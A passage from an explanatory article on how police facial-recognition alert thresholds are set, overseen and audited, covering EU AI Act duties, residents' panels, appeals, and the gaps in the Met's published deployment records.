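The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't bind British police, regulates the process in more detail but doesn't set a maximum error rate either. It classes remote face recognition as high-risk, which brings three relevant duties:

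- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level, and how it is measured, in the instructions.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to oversee the system and override it. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police if it considers this disproportionate.
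- **Effects on people (Article 27).** Before first using the system, a public body must assess who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, they need permission from a court or an independent authority. The three duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one, so the date may have changed.

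In an urgent case, the police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. The campaign group Liberty wants Britain to copy this procedure. It would also suit alert thresholds. Suffolk police could lower theirs immediately after an attack but would have to justify the change to someone outside the force by the next day.

### Giving exposed people a say

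Ministers and police chiefs often cite surveys of public support for facial recognition, but support for the technology doesn't reveal what alert threshold people want. A Home Office survey in 2025 found that 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Someone can support the cameras and still want a stricter threshold. To learn what threshold people want, researchers have to ask about the trade-off between false alerts and missed matches.

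A panel of residents could help set the threshold without knowing what a similarity score is. Each resident could say how many innocent people the police may stop for five minutes in order to find one more person wanted for a serious crime. If the median answer were 20, the force could keep lowering its threshold until the next step would add more than 20 false alerts for each extra true one.

The medical surveys suggest that answers would vary widely, and residents who never expect to be stopped might accept too many false alerts because other people would lose the time. A panel should therefore include plenty of people who often walk past the cameras, and people from groups with higher false-alert rates. It should report the range of answers as well as the median.

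There is little evidence on whether panels can choose sensible thresholds. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022) used public engagement research and a legal review to argue for new legislation on biometrics, but choosing an error rate is harder than supporting a law. Police chiefs say they work with local ethics panels. Britain's medical screening committee may be a closer model because it recommends cut-offs.

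A regulator could test the idea cheaply by giving the same evidence to several randomly chosen panels from the same city. Their answers would be a useful guide if they settled on ratios between 15 and 25, but if the ratios ran from 3 to 300, the result would depend mostly on who was chosen for the panel.

Publishing thresholds also gives people some influence. PoliticsHome could question Suffolk's willingness to go below 0.55 because the force had published its policy. But publication helps only if someone with the power to object reads the policy.

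An appeal helps one person at a time. According to Holgate and Farbey, the cameras had matched Thompson with his brother, whom the police suspected of seriously injuring him. Officers held Thompson although they doubted he was the right man. Ten months later, the Met agreed to pay him a settlement. It also tightened its policy and raised its minimum threshold that year, but it had decided to review the policy before he sued, so we can't credit his lawsuit with either change.

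A stricter threshold might not protect someone like Thompson, because brothers can look very alike. While his brother is on the watch list, the cameras could flag him every time he passes. An appeals body could order the force to use a different photograph or to warn officers about the resemblance, which would help him without making the system miss other people on the list.

### What an outsider needs to check a threshold

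The Met publishes more than many operators, but its 2026 deployment record still leaves out much of what an auditor would need.

| What to record | What it is needed for | In the Met's deployment record? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, watch-list size and software version | Comparing deployments | All but the software version |
| Faces scanned, and true, false and unconfirmed alerts | False-alert rate and precision | Yes |
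| Results of sending known people past the cameras | Hit rate | No |
| What happened to each person wrongly flagged | Harm done by a false alert | No |
| Ethnicity, sex and age of people scanned and people flagged | Differences between groups | No |
| Who approved the threshold, and why | Holding someone responsible | No |

Some of this information has to be collected on the day. The Met's software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, a safeguard that the Court of Appeal called "crucial", and the force deletes each watch list within 24 hours. An auditor who arrives a week later can't find out whom the cameras missed. Test runs with volunteers would measure the hit rate without weakening the safeguard. If the cameras recognised the volunteers on 360 of 400 passes, the hit rate would be about 90%, give or take three percentage points.

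The record gives the number of arrests and other outcomes at each deployment but doesn't separate true alerts from false ones. Of ten people the cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke briefly to six and didn't stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. A regulator would want the same information about every false alert, including how long the stop lasted and whether officers searched, handcuffed or threatened the person.

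Eight of ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 report involved Black people, the BBC reports. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether that is right depends partly on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and everyone was equally likely to be flagged, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a third were Black, it would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The make-up of the watch list matters too, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who looks like them. An observer could estimate the share of passers-by who are Black by counting a sample, and the force could count the share on the watch list before deleting it.

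Publishing the raw counts also lets outsiders catch mistakes. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police record gives a false-alert rate of 0.00008%. The same row shows one false alert among 12,308 faces, which is 0.008%, a hundred times as high.
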